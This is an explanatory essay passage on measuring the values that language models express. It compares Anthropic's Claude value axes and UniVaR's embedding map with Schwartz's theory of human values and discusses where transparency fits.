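Together, the four axes capture 15% of the variation. If the 339 values were unrelated and equally variable, four axes would capture only about 1%, so the pattern is real, but it leaves out most of the variation.

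The differences between models are small. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are 0.38 standard deviations apart on the first axis. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time. Claude's expressed values also varied by language, with the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic points out that two people asking about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could get different impressions of its quality.

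### Where transparency belongs on the circle

Huang, Durmus and colleagues report that every value on Schwartz's list seems to have an equivalent in their taxonomy. It is harder to match every value in the taxonomy to one on a human list, because few human lists include epistemic values such as logical coherence. Transparency, which is common in the taxonomy, partly meets Schwartz's requirement that a value apply across situations. Its frequency varied less from task to task, relative to its average, than that of any other value they report.

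Transparency is not among Schwartz's ten values, but his older questionnaire lists honesty under benevolence. That would put transparency next to caring and dependability. The studies of model output suggest other positions:

| Basis for placing it | Close to transparency | On the far side |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's list, through honesty | Caring, dependability | Power, achievement |
| ValueLex, under integrity | Fairness, accountability | None |
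| Claude's warmth–rigour axis | Accuracy, rigour | Encouragement, positive framing |
| Claude's candour–execution axis | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results, optimisation |

The last row fits the circle fairly well, because a focus on results resembles achievement, which is opposite benevolence. The warmth–rigour axis does not fit, because honesty and kindness belong to the same value on the circle, but in Claude's conversations transparency tends to appear when encouragement does not. Honesty and kindness can conflict, for example when someone has to comment on a friend's weak business plan.

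This is consistent with Schwartz's circle, which describes differences between people. Someone can value both honesty and kindness more than most people do and still have to choose between them in a particular conversation. But much of an assistant's work consists of such choices, and the ten-value list doesn't show them because it puts both options under benevolence.

Schwartz's list of human values distinguishes between motives. A person may be open about a product's faults out of concern for the buyer, because the law requires it, or to protect a reputation. Schwartz would classify the first motive as benevolence, the second as conformity, and the third perhaps as security or face. The label "transparency" covers all three, as well as different acts, such as admitting uncertainty and explaining one's reasoning.

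Objectivity, the 20th value in some collections, may be a better match when transparency means accuracy about evidence. Researchers could look for its place on the circle by correlating it with every other value across conversations. If it correlated with two distant values but not with those between them, it would have no natural place there.

Matching words to values automatically can hide a poor fit. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) links words to Schwartz's ten values by how much weight a model gives each value when the word appears. It then rescales the scores so that each word's strongest value gets 1, even if the word fits none of the values well.

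### UniVaR, a map without named values

In *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that any short list of values leaves too much out. Their system, UniVaR, turns a question and a model's answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that don't individually stand for named values.

They still started from human lists, collecting 87 values from Schwartz's work, the World Values Survey and other sources. They then had a language model write about 50 questions for each value. One example is whether to work overtime to finish a project or delegate tasks to protect work-life balance. After filtering and paraphrasing, they had 21,480 questions, which they translated into 25 languages.

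Eight models answered the questions for training, and seven more were kept for testing. The researchers translated all the non-English questions and answers back into English, so that the embedding could not simply recognise the language. They then trained a small text-embedding network on about a million question-answer pairs. For each combination of model and language, such as ChatGPT in Chinese, the network receives two different sets of answers. Training makes their embeddings similar to each other and different from those of other combinations:

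loss = −log [exp(s₁/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)]

Here s₁ is the similarity to the matching set, the sum runs over all the sets in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. Suppose τ is 0.5 and the similarities are 0.8 for the matching set and 0.2 and 0.1 for two others. The fraction is then about 0.65 and the loss 0.44. If training changes the similarities to 0.9, 0 and 0, the fraction rises to about 0.75 and the loss falls to 0.29.

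UniVaR maps model outputs using only the text of questions and answers. It doesn't use the activations of the model under study, so it also works with closed models such as ChatGPT. Its training labels are combinations of model and language rather than values, so the network can use anything that distinguishes these combinations, including how often a model declines to give advice.

The main test measured how often a classifier correctly identified the model and language an answer came from. With 127 possible combinations, random guessing would be right about 0.8% of the time. A nearest-neighbour classifier was right 20.4% of the time with UniVaR and 4.0% with the best ordinary embedding. With a trained linear classifier the gap was smaller, at 18.7% against 11.8%.

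To check whether UniVaR relied on style, the researchers repeated the nearest-neighbour test with questions unrelated to values, such as requests for computer code. UniVaR's accuracy fell to about 2.6%. But its training questions were all about values, so it might do badly on code whether or not it relies on style. Questions about taste, such as which of two phones to buy, would be a closer comparison.

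On UniVaR's two-dimensional map, answers in the same language cluster together even when they come from different models. Chinese, Japanese and Korean are close together. So are German, French and Spanish, and so are Arabic, Indonesian and Malay. English is some distance from the other European languages, as it is on a well-known map based on the World Values Survey. Cahyawijaya and colleagues conclude that models take on much of the culture of the language they are using.

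The researchers' examples can be interpreted in other ways. When asked in English about taking an experimental vaccine, ChatGPT tells the user to consult a professional, while in Chinese it recommends vaccination. The researchers interpret the English answer as reflecting freedom of choice and the Chinese answer as reflecting social responsibility. But the English answer could also come from safety training that teaches the model not to give medical advice, if that training works better in English. This would fit Anthropic's finding that Claude is most cautious in English.

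### The case for human theories

Psychological theories make predictions that can turn out to be wrong. Value vectors match Schwartz's circle only partly, and moral vectors mostly don't form the groups that Moral Foundations Theory predicts. Both results are informative because psychologists had published the predictions years earlier. A count of the values in Claude's conversations can be inaccurate, but it doesn't give researchers a similar prediction to test.

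A list drawn from what models write can gain this advantage. If warmth and rigour compete, training a future model to be warmer should make it less rigorous, even if nobody intends that. Anthropic could write down this prediction and test it on the next model.

Theories of human values also allow researchers to compare models with people. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) places models and respondents to the World Values Survey on one map based on Schwartz's ten values. Anthropic's axes have no human reference group, so they can't show whether Claude is more cautious than a human adviser. Huang, Durmus and colleagues extracted users' values too, but only those stated explicitly, and the users were mostly asking for help rather than giving it. Applying the same extraction to conversations with human doctors, teachers or career advisers would give a fairer comparison.

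A map fixed by human data has the opposite weakness, because every model gets a position on it even if models differ mainly in something the survey never measured, such as whether they admit uncertainty. Researchers could address both problems by keeping Schwartz's values and adding a few that recur in model output. To add transparency as a value, for example, they could compute its vector alongside the 20 that Abootorabi and colleagues studied and check whether it points towards benevolence, objectivity or neither.
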